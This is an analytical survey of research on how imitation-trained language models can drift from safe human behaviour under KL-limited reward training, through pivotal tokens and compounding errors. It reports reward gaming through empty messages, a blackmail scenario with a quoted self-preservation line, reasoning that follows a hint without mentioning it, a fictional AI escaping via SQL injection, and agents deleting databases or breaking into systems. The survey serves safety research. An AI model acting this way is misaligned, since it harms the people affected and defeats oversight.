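The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its base model during reward training is usually a KL divergence. If the base model were a perfect copy of a trustworthy person, a small total divergence would make the chatbot very unlikely to do anything that person almost never does. Cohen and colleagues show that this protection can fail when the copy is only approximate, even if it is an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs every hypothesis by how well it fits the evidence.

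Two policies can each have a small KL divergence from a third while one has an infinite divergence from the other. Suppose the bookkeeper never pays unknown accounts, but her imitator does so 1% of the time because its records can't rule it out. A trained agent that also pays them 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the bookkeeper. If the agent pays them every time, its divergence from the imitator is still only 4.6 nats.

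The paper's main theorem concerns behaviour after an event that has never occurred, such as the company's first invoice in a foreign currency. For every hypothesis about the bookkeeper, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until that event and reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. The records fit both equally well, because the event isn't in them. An ideal predictor weights hypotheses by the length of their programs, halving the weight for each additional bit. If the switch takes n more bits to describe, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the first.

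An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue its reward while diverging from the imitator by a total of about n bits, or 0.69n nats. A switch that took 29 bits to describe would add 20 nats of divergence. A realistic one would add more, since its program must specify the event, the reward and a method of searching for good actions. But this total doesn't depend on how long the agent runs afterwards, so a limit on divergence that grows with every step will eventually permit it. The theorem applies no matter how safely the demonstrator behaved. A strategy that is simple to describe requires little divergence, and "maximise the reward" is simple to describe even if carrying it out takes great ability. This is the reverse of what Kosoy's assumption needs.

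More training data hardly helps, because although the imitator becomes a better predictor in familiar circumstances, simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the way makers of self-driving cars keep having trouble with new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

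Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make matters worse, even with a perfect imitator. If the agent had to stay within a total variation distance of 0.01 from the imitator, it could move one percentage point of probability from low-reward actions to whichever action earns the most reward, even one the bookkeeper would never take. The paper proves that, under this limit, only reward-optimal actions become more likely. A finite limit on KL divergence at least prevents the agent from taking actions to which the imitator gives zero probability.

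Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the unchanged base model played the student. A separate sentiment model scored the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward the more positive they were. The agent had a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the base model per 256-token conversation.

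The agents learned to have the teacher send empty messages. The student tended to reply with empty messages too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Short exchanges also left room for more of them. The agent with 20 nats used much of its budget on the first few messages. After that, staying silent used almost no more of it, because the base model was by then predicting empty messages. This agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The agent with 10 nats used most of its budget trying to keep the conversation silent, with moderate success.

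Another language model compared the conversations and preferred the base model as the teacher over the 20-nat agent in about 89% of cases and over the 10-nat agent in about 85%. Lengthening the conversation while keeping the total budget fixed reduced the divergence per token, but empty messages stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

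They also argue that the agent had moved further from people than from the base model. A budget of 10 nats is enough for the agent to always do something that the base model does in about one in 22,000 conversations. They found it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the base model was far more likely than people to behave in this simple but inhuman way, and training with a reward led the agent to it.

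The experiment tests only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but not because it maximises the reward, and the theorem relies on that link to predict much worse outcomes. The paper describes its models and training as too weak to show those outcomes. The harm was also mild, and the agent was rewarded for results, unlike a pure imitator. Such strange behaviours remain rare when people only sample from the base model.

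The proposed remedy is to measure the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator of 2022, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives it. Suppose three equally weighted models give a payment to an unknown account probabilities of 1%, one in a million and zero. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages these to about 0.3%, so an agent can make the payment with certainty while diverging from the imitator by 5.7 nats. The cautious imitator gives the payment zero probability, so no finite limit on divergence allows it. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent that stays within a given divergence from the imitator also stays within that divergence from the demonstrator.

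Such an agent will sometimes have no action it is allowed to take, and must then stop or ask for help. Staying close to human behaviour could also limit how far it can surpass people. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows a practical way to build the cautious imitator. One could train several networks and treat their disagreement as a warning, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses. Hubinger had argued in the 2021 debate that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike, so they may all make the same mistake without disagreeing.

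## Whether a few tokens decide the outcome of a text

An imitator can spread its divergence over thousands of steps or concentrate it in one. Concentrating it is more dangerous if a text contains *pivotal* steps, where the choice greatly changes the probability of the final outcome. Researchers can conveniently look for such steps in language models, because they can restart a model from the same point in a text as often as they like.

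### Finding a pivotal token by resampling

To measure a token's effect, researchers have the model finish the text many times from just before the token and many times from just after it. They then compare how often each set of continuations reaches a given result.

Suppose a supplier emails the company to say that its bank details have changed, and the bookkeeper's imitator begins its reply with "Thank you, I have". In 30 of 100 continuations from that point, it accepts the new details without checking them. The choice between "updated" and "asked" as the next word is pivotal, because the imitator accepts the details unchecked in 95 of 100 continuations after "updated" but in only 2 of 100 after "asked", as in "asked a colleague to call you".

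The three figures are related, because the probability of a result before a token is the average of its probabilities after each possible token, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. If the imitator writes "updated" 30% of the time and "asked" 70% of the time, the average is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 2%, or about 30%. This also limits how pivotal a predictable token can be. A token that the model writes 99% of the time can change the probability of any result by at most one percentage point.

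The method is noisy and requires a lot of computation. With 100 continuations, an estimate of 30% has a standard error of about five percentage points, and *Forking Fast* (2026) notes that sampling noise can look like a real change. Testing every token of a 1,000-token answer with 64 continuations each requires a model to generate about 32 million tokens.

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early version that needs less computation, called pivotal token search. It splits an answer into parts, and keeps splitting any part that changes the chance of success by more than a set amount. In one maths problem, OpenAI's GPT-4o started with a 31% chance of success. Writing "negative" made success likely, although the model gave "product" a higher probability at that point. The Microsoft researchers found that pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. Two ways of clearing fractions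 from an equation may be equally valid, but a model may be more likely to finish correctly with one of them. They used such pairs of tokens to train phi-4, a small language model.

### How often one token changes the outcome

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 30 examples from each of seven tasks. At every point in an answer, they tried each token that the model had at least a 5% chance of writing and generated 30 continuations from it. They found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions and 27% of answers to school maths problems. The figure was 7% for short stories and zero for a puzzle about coin flips.

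One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The model's most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until it wrote "Mia". After that, it nearly always settled on Mia Sara, who was born in a different year.

Pivotal tokens can also look trivial. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from a small Llama model, including a problem about a birthday outing. When the model put a comma after "There are 4 friends", it then left the host out of its calculation. When it wrote "invited" instead, it counted the host and got the right answer.

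The largest recent count covers only tokens that make the outcome worse. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven small open models answer 230 maths problems each and sampled 64 continuations after every token. They called a token a cliff if the chance of a correct answer fell by more than a threshold, which included a margin for noise. The number of cliffs depends heavily on that threshold.

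| Smallest drop that counts | Cliff tokens in 1,610 answers | Average number of answers per cliff |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 points | 709 | 2 |
| 29 to 34 points | 202 | 8 |
| 40 to 43 points | 120 | 13 |
| 50 to 52 points | 80 | 20 |

Ko and colleagues base their main results on the first row, but many of those cliffs are probably not real. In Qwen3-8B, 48% of them occurred at tokens that the model had at least a 99% chance of writing. Such a token can lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point, so the larger drops measured there must be sampling error. Even a rare error will occur many times when researchers test every token in 1,610 answers.

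Fresh continuations support this reading for some models. Ko and colleagues took wrong answers that contained a cliff and restarted the model just before and just after the first one. On 14 competition-style problems, Gemma-3-4B succeeded 48% of the time when restarted before the cliff and 39% when restarted after it, a gap half the size of the smallest drop that counts as a cliff. But for Llama-3.1-8B, on 21 easier problems, the rates were 60% and 23%, so some single tokens do have a large effect. The last row of the table is the safest guide, and it suggests that at most about one answer in twenty contains a token that lowers the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

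Papers also define critical tokens differently. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) counts a token as critical only if every likely alternative leads to a wrong answer, and it tests each alternative with a single continuation. A token that only improves the odds of a correct answer would often not count as critical.

### Uncertain tokens and pivotal tokens

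Because resampling takes so much compute, many researchers look for tokens with high entropy, where the model is unsure what to write next. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while reasoning about competition maths. About half had entropy below 0.01 nats, meaning the model was almost certain of them. A fifth had entropy above 0.672 nats. The most uncertain tokens were often words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "however", "because" and "suppose".

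Wang and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning, using only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. Qwen3-32B scored 56.7% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 45.6% when they trained it on all tokens. The smaller Qwen3-8B did about equally well either way. Training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

The experiment shows that models learn most from uncertain tokens, but it doesn't show that each one decides an answer. The bookkeeper's choice between "travel" and "entertainment" has an entropy of 0.693 nats, which would put it in the top fifth of tokens by entropy, yet hardly anything depends on it. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives a similar example from real text, where a model's prediction is split between "company" and "company's".

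Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured how much the choice of token at an uncertain point affects the outcome. They took 500 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six attempts out of eight, and picked a point in each solution where the model's entropy was in the top 5%. They sampled 128 continuations for every token with at least a 1% chance of coming next. The success rates for the best and worst tokens differed by only 7.3 percentage points on average, and by more than 14.1 points in a tenth of cases.

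Even these gaps probably overstate the real differences between tokens. If five tokens were equally good and each led to success half the time, chance alone would put about ten percentage points between the best and worst success rates measured from 128 continuations of each. Most places where the next token is uncertain therefore don't decide the outcome, even in problems the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

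### Sentences that set the direction

A decision can be spread over several tokens, so other researchers resample whole sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. They took 20 of its solutions to ten maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations and compared those that began with a sentence of a different meaning with those that kept the original.

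Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that did calculations. When the researchers instead interrupted the model and made it answer at once, calculations seemed to matter most. The two results are compatible, because an earlier plan may have determined which calculations the model would do.

In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and two colleagues applied the method to a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee by threatening to reveal his affair. They took 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Sentences in which the model planned the threat affected the outcome more than sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which had almost no effect.

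In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They collected 40 pieces of reasoning in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question and had the model continue from longer and longer portions of that reasoning. The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no sudden jump at any one sentence. With the hint present, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it reconsidered less.

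The hint made the model deviate in a particular direction over many sentences, as the first view of how imitators cause harm predicts. The blackmail plans are closer to what the second view predicts, though a plan is still at least a sentence long, and the model has to carry it out.

### Two models that agree on almost every token

None of these studies compares a model with the people it imitates. The closest is *Sparse but Critical* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with versions of it trained with reinforcement learning on maths. The base model's token probabilities were almost identical to one trained version's at more than 98% of positions, and to another's at more than 83%.

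The team then had the first trained version write solutions to AIME problems from 2024, with the base model choosing the token at the positions where the two models' predictions differed most. Replacing about 29 tokens per answer, or 5%, cut accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%, about the base model's own level. When the base model wrote the solutions and the trained model supplied about 38 tokens per answer, accuracy rose from 8% to 25%. The second trained version was much stronger, and erasing its advantage required replacing 173 tokens per answer, or about 10%.

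If we treat the base model as an imperfect copy of the trained one, the copy can match the original at almost every token and still lose two thirds of its accuracy. Most of the replacement tokens looked reasonable, so a reader checking them one at a time would have noticed little. But accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, so no single token was responsible. The replacements all came from the weaker model, so the dozens of deviations all leaned toward what that model would write. Random errors at the same positions might do less damage.

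The comparison probably understates the copying problem. The team found that training a model to imitate example answers changed its probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. Both methods changed the probabilities most near the start of an answer. Safety training can also act mainly on the first few tokens.

### Why average error hides pivotal mistakes

Suppose one token in 1,000 is pivotal and an imitator gets 5% of pivotal tokens wrong. Those mistakes add only 0.00005 (0.001 × 0.05) to its average error per token. Yet if each text has 1,000 tokens, one of them pivotal, one text in twenty goes wrong. If each text has 10,000 tokens, ten of them pivotal, about 40% of texts contain at least one pivotal mistake.

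These mistakes are also hard to see in the training loss, like errors on the bookkeeper's twenty large payments. If the demonstrator never makes the mistake, an imitator with a 5% chance of making it has an average loss only about 0.00005 nats per token higher.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a similar distinction into a formula for the chance that a whole text is correct:

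P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k).

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of "key" tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. If every token in a 1,000-token text had a 1% chance of ruining it, the text would be correct about 4 times in 100,000. If only 50 of those tokens carried that risk, it would be correct 61% of the time.

Under the formula, long texts look safer, but a few tokens account for most of the remaining risk. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. A model's prediction error on those tokens correlated very closely with its performance on tasks, while its error on the other 91% was almost unrelated to performance. Arbuzov and colleagues took no measurements themselves, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates together. Their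 key tokens also differ slightly from pivotal ones, because a token can depend on distant context without affecting the outcome.

A follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), argues that errors are repetitive as well as sparse. It cites a catalogue that sorts the failures of 83 models into 17 categories, with most failures in a few of the categories. Many copies of a model might therefore make errors at the same kind of pivotal token.

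### From wrong answers to harm

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether an answer is correct, which doesn't settle whether it is harmful, since a wrong answer to a maths problem harms nobody and a correct answer can be part of a harmful plan. The problems are also unusual, because researchers often choose ones that a model solves only some of the time. The Microsoft team used questions with a success rate between 20% and 80%, since pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard tasks. Pivotal tokens may be rarer in ordinary text than in these studies.

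Texts can also recover from a bad token. In one of Ko and colleagues' examples, the chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and later from 44% to 16% at another. The model then wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic, and the chance rose to 80%. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that the chance of a correct answer often falls while a model follows a tangent and rises again afterwards. Such a recovery only helps if it happens before the model takes an action that nobody can undo.

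A token can also be pivotal because the demonstrator was undecided. If the bookkeeper herself would write "updated" in 30% of her replies to the supplier, the imitator copies her perfectly, and the fault is her carelessness. If she would write it only 1% of the time, she would accept the new bank details in about 3% of cases, compared with the imitator's 30%. The difference is the product of two factors:

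(0.30 − 0.01) × (0.95 − 0.02) ≈ 0.27.

The first factor is how far the imitator deviates from people at that word, and the second is how much the word affects the outcome. Resampling a model measures only the second factor. Measuring the first requires a comparison with people, who may not treat the word as a commitment. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that someone who accidentally says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to match, whereas a language model might.

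Finding the tokens that lead to rare harms requires a different way of sampling. Suppose the chance of a harmful outcome is one in a million before a certain token and 50% after it. By the averaging rule, the model has at most a two-in-a-million chance of writing that token, so a hundred ordinary continuations would almost certainly not include it.

A direct test could use a simulated company, with a payment to an unverified account as the harmful outcome. Researchers would train an imitator on the records of real bookkeepers and have it handle the company's emails and invoices. At each step they would make it write unlikely tokens as well as likely ones, then sample continuations and check the simulated accounts for such payments. When a token greatly raised the chance of harm, they would give the same history to bookkeepers and record how often they made the same choice. Multiplying the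 two factors at each step would show whether the extra harm came from a few steps or from many.

The blackmail experiment has a harmful outcome but no human comparison. It also began with responses that had already ended in blackmail, so it cannot show how often a pivotal step leads to blackmail. The human comparison would be the hardest part of the direct test, because showing that people rarely make a choice takes many answers. If none of 300 bookkeepers made a certain choice, researchers could be 95% confident only that people make it less than 1% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million answers.

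## Whether one error makes the next more likely

The five-step fraud was improbable because the imitator's errors were independent. It became more than 70,000 times as likely once each error had an even chance of causing the next. Real imitators fall somewhere between these cases. After a mistake, an imitator may get lost and make more mistakes of every kind. It may also repeat the kind of mistake it has already made, which is more dangerous because repeated errors are more likely to add up to coherent harm.

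### How a first mistake leads to others

A driving system that learns by imitating a careful driver trains almost entirely on views from the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the edge, the view no longer resembles its training data, so it is more likely to steer wrongly again. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) calls this a vicious cycle and notes that such a system often performs far worse on the road than its error on data held out from training would suggest.

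Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how many mistakes the cycle can cause. If an imitator has an average error rate of ε in situations the demonstrator gets into, it can make up to T²ε mistakes, on average, over T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, that is 10 mistakes. An imitator that kept the same error rate after a mistake would average only Tε, or 0.1.

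The figure of 10 describes an extreme case. Suppose the imitator has a 10% chance of making a mistake on the first of the 100 steps, and makes no mistakes later unless it has already made one. Not counting mistakes that follow from the first, its average error rate is still 0.001 per step. But if it can never recover, one run in ten is wrong at every step, which averages 10 mistakes per run. If the first mistake can instead come at any step, with a 0.001 chance at each, the average is 4.9, because a later first mistake leaves fewer steps to get wrong.

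Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also quote a formula for a milder case, which fits a sequence where a second mistake cancels the first. The gap between recovering and not recovering widens quickly as the task gets longer:

| What happens after a mistake (ε = 0.001) | Average mistakes in 100 steps | Average mistakes in 10,000 steps |
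|---|---|---|
| The imitator recovers at once | 0.1 | 10 |
| A second mistake cancels the first | 4.7 | 4,750 |
| The imitator never recovers | 4.9 | 9,001 |

Ross and colleagues prove a better limit, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. The definition of u, like that of Christiano's ρ, assumes good behaviour after the wrong step. For 100 steps, the limit is again 0.1 if u is 1, but it returns to 10 if one wrong action can spoil all 100 steps even when the demonstrator takes over. The better limit also requires a low error rate in the situations the imitator gets into, and the demonstrator's records may contain none of these.

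Their training method, DAgger, is designed to supply the missing examples. The imitator does the work, the demonstrator says what she would have done in each situation that arises, and the engineers add her answers to the records and retrain the imitator. A bookkeeper can thus teach the imitator to repair a botched ledger, a task of which her own tidy ledgers contain no examples. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods.

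### When the length of the task does not matter

The T²ε limit takes the error rate as given, but records of longer tasks also contain more steps to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that an imitator trained with the log loss can do as well on long tasks as on short ones, given the same number of recorded runs.

Suppose a bookkeeper always acts the same way in the same circumstances, and a candidate model would deviate from her at least once in a working day with probability d. The probability that the candidate matches n recorded days perfectly is at most e^(−dn). With a million candidates and 1,850 recorded days, there is less than a 1% chance that any candidate with d above 1% matches every day. This bound does not depend on the number of entries in a day. A longer day gives a bad candidate more chances to go wrong at work, but it also makes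 the records more likely to rule that candidate out.

The general result requires that one of the candidates be a true model of the demonstrator and that the set of candidates not become more complex as the task gets longer. It also requires a fixed limit on the damage a whole run can do, because otherwise a longer run can do more. Even then, the theorem shows only that a first deviation is rare, not that the imitator can recover from one.

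The problem is harder for robots, because their actions are often continuous quantities such as steering angles. Unlike the bookkeeper's ledger headings, which an imitator can match exactly, a driver's steering angle can almost never be matched exactly, so the imitator is slightly wrong at nearly every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If an error grew by 10% at each step, a thousandth of a degree would become about 14 degrees after 100 steps.

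This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out if nobody intervenes. In the proof, the imitator can't tell from the records which of two systems it is controlling, and the actions that steady one system destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in either system, but it would not imitate the expert.

The result covers imitators that learn only from records, don't know how the system responds to their actions, and choose actions by a smooth rule with at most some uniform noise. Simchowitz and colleagues show that imitators can avoid the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. More complex methods, such as committing to several actions at a time, can also help. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from records can rule out exponential growth in errors. For discrete choices such as words or ledger entries, errors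 compound far more slowly, at most in proportion to a power of the sequence's length.

### Errors in a language model's own context

A language model's earlier answers stay in its context, the text it reads before writing the next word. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors in the context cause new ones. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so no mistake counted twice.

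Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to reach that point.

The length of the conversation could explain some of this decline, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the models became. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after 100 turns without errors, got worse when errors were present.

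Qwen3 models that reason in writing before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped models that answered directly. Asking models to check their own work had mixed results.

Adding numbers is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for a similar effect in more realistic work by reading descriptions of failed runs by AI agents. They judged that earlier mistakes had contributed to new ones in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks. These judgements are rough, and because the sample contained only failures, we can't use them to estimate how often an agent recovers from a first mistake.

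Evidence from ordinary conversation is harder to interpret. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on requests given either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the request came in pieces, and they concluded that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model, and report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding greatly reduced the drop. The running-total experiment is better evidence that one error makes the next more likely, because it varied the share of errors while keeping the task and its length the same.

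Getting lost can make a harmful plan more likely even if the extra errors are random. If the bookkeeper's imitator made ten times as many errors all year, each of the five errors in the fraud would be ten times as likely. The upper limit on the fraud's probability would then rise by a factor of 100,000, from about 8 in 100 million to about 8 in 1,000.

### Repeating the same mistake

The running-total experiment counted errors but did not test whether they resembled one another. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, did so with seven small open models and a set of graduate-level science questions, each with one correct and three wrong options. They inserted a wrong answer into the conversation several times, as if the model had given it, and then asked the question again. If new errors were random, about a third of them would match the planted one. The actual shares were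 much higher, as these four models show:

| Model | After 2 planted errors | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 65% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 90% | 94% |

The models also made more errors overall. Across six sets of multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of three small models fell by 10% to 42% after one planted error and by 24% to 62% after five. A model's ability to answer a question well on its own was a poor predictor of whether it would resist the planted answer.

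Larger models had the same weakness. On 43 problems about shapes, planted errors reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. Gemini was allowed to reason before answering, so the protection that Sinha and colleagues found does not extend to every model and task. One difference between the studies is that Sinha and colleagues gave their models a new sum at each turn, whereas Nam and colleagues repeated the same question and the user never objected to the wrong answer.

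In another test, Nam and colleagues asked the three larger models to take sides on 56 controversial claims. The models departed from their usual side less than 5% of the time. When the conversation showed a user taking the opposite side, the models switched to it in 18% of answers. When it showed the model itself taking that side, they switched in 28%.

These experiments show that once errors start, they can be frequent and share a direction. The experiments don't show how often a model would start such a run by itself, because the researchers supplied the first errors and often repeated them. A tendency to copy repeated text could also explain much of the effect.

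### Why a predictor learns the wrong lesson from its own slips

Another reason a system trained on human records would continue as it began is that, to predict people well, it has to work out from their past behaviour what sort of people they are. Suppose the company's records come from many bookkeepers, 99% of whom are careful and skip a required check on 1% of payments. The other 1% are careless and skip it half the time.

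| What the records show | Probability that the bookkeeper is careless | Probability that she skips the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 1.5% |
| One skipped check | 34% | 17% |
| Two skipped checks in a row | 96% | 48% |

These inferences are correct for a real bookkeeper. But if the imitator skips a check because of a copying error, the skipped check is not evidence about any bookkeeper. An ordinary predictor still treats it as evidence and continues as a careless bookkeeper would.

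*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The records show an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. An imitator without that knowledge has to pick a box at random. Because the expert's choice was always right, the imitator then predicts with certainty that its own box contains the prize, although the probability is still one half.

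They also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the records chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When the imitator pulls an arm and loses, the loss cuts the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third. But the imitator also counts its own pull as an expert's choice, which multiplies those odds by six, so even a losing pull doubles them. In two of the three sample runs, the imitator settled on a wrong arm.

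The remedy is to treat the imitator's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about what an expert knew. Let θ be the hidden fact, such as which arm is best, a the imitator's action and o the result. The ordinary and corrected inferences are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

Here do(a) means the imitator chose the action itself. The corrected version leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen that action. With this change, the imitator ended up mostly choosing the best arm in all three sample runs.

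Better copying reduces the risk of getting lost, but Ortega and colleagues show that more data does not remove self-delusion if the imitator cannot see something the expert knew. Their theory also suggests that even a perfect copy's slips are not independent. An exact imitator of the whole group of bookkeepers would behave like a careless one in 1% of its runs. It would skip all of the first five checks in about 3 of every 10,000 runs, whereas independent slips at the same average rate would do this less than once in a billion runs. A plan that needs several slips is therefore far more likely than it would be if slips were independent, although the imitator is not deviating, since the group itself behaves this way.

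The effect is small when other evidence shows whom the imitator is copying. After ten proper checks in a row, one skipped check leaves only about a 1 in 1,800 chance that the bookkeeper is careless. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect self-delusion to be negligible when the imitator's observations are informative enough. The effect matters most near the start of a task or when the instructions are vague.

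### A model that takes itself for a fictional AI

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) depicts an extreme case of self-delusion. A model called HQU reads an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that wants to make paperclips. Clippy's situation resembles its own, so HQU assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. Its choices begin to shift towards what Clippy would do, such as learning to hack. Because Clippy would be more likely than a safe AI to behave this way, HQU raises the probability to 0.1%. It then breaks into another computer and becomes almost certain that it is Clippy.

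HQU learns to maximise a reward as well as to imitate, so it is not a pure imitator. Its choices first shift because being Clippy would bring an enormous reward. In a pure imitator, the process would have to start another way, such as with a copying error or a prompt that begins a story about a dangerous AI.

Cohen and Hutter say that Branwen considers the scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely. They reply to it in two steps, first asking why an imitator would believe that its text came from a story about a superintelligence when it learned from data produced by people on Earth. They think this would happen only if someone deliberately began such a story. That is less reassuring for a chatbot, because its instructions often tell it that it is an AI. Much of what people have written about AIs with goals is fiction, so the model has some reason to draw on that fiction.

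Cohen and Hutter next suppose that the imitator does continue the story. It would then write what a human author would write, and no human author knows how to take over the world. The author could outline a strategy, and the character could win in the story, but the same words would not work in reality. They argue that this would be true even if the character's actions were sent to a computer connected to the internet.

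This reply is strong when the harm is control over all of humanity, but much weaker for smaller harms, because people know how to commit fraud and break into computers, and have published instructions. HQU escapes by SQL injection, a well-known attack in which the attacker enters database commands into a poorly written web form. An author who knew the subject could include a working example in the story.

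Unlike a novelist's text, the text a coding agent writes today can run as a command, as the deletion of PocketOS's database showed. The agent can read the result and try something else, so it doesn't need a complete plan when it starts. Actions meant for an exercise can also work in the real world, as when Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests.

Cohen and Hutter's reply works only if the character is no more capable than its author. This should hold for a pure imitator, but reward training can give a model skills that its human authors lacked, while the model may still draw its character from what they wrote. This does not refute Cohen and Hutter, who exclude agents with strong reward training from their safety claim. But their reply gives little reassurance that such an agent won't act out a harmful character, though none of these incidents came close to control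 over humanity.

### Learning to continue from its own text

An imitator's training loss measures only how well it continues what people have done, not how well it continues its own work, which may contain mistakes that no person would make. The KL divergence with the demonstrator as its first argument has the same limitation, because it averages over the demonstrator's histories. The 2022 bounds of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use the divergence with the imitator as its first argument, which averages over the imitator's histories, so they already allow for one error leading to another.

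One way to close the gap is to train the model on text it has written itself. Sinha and colleagues trace this idea to a 2015 proposal to use reinforcement learning against "exposure bias", the same problem at the level of single words. They suggest that reinforcement learning may be one reason the reasoning models were not affected by their past errors. But reinforcement learning also rewards a model for the results of its behaviour, and the argument that errors will be scattered depends on there being no such selection. DAgger avoids this selection, but it needs a demonstrator who remains available to say what she would have done. Ortega and colleagues need similar answers to correct self-delusion, and in 2021 they considered doing so from fixed records alone an open problem.

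Nam and colleagues added planted errors to the reward training of three small models. When a conversation later contained planted errors, these models were on average 43% more accurate than models with ordinary reward training, but they were not reliably better at correcting their own earlier attempts. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research finding that language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is, which may explain part of the difficulty. For the bookkeeper's imitator, a reviewer who marks the wrong entries would therefore probably do more to stop a run of errors than an instruction to check its own work.

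## Whether the errors of present models are random or lean one way

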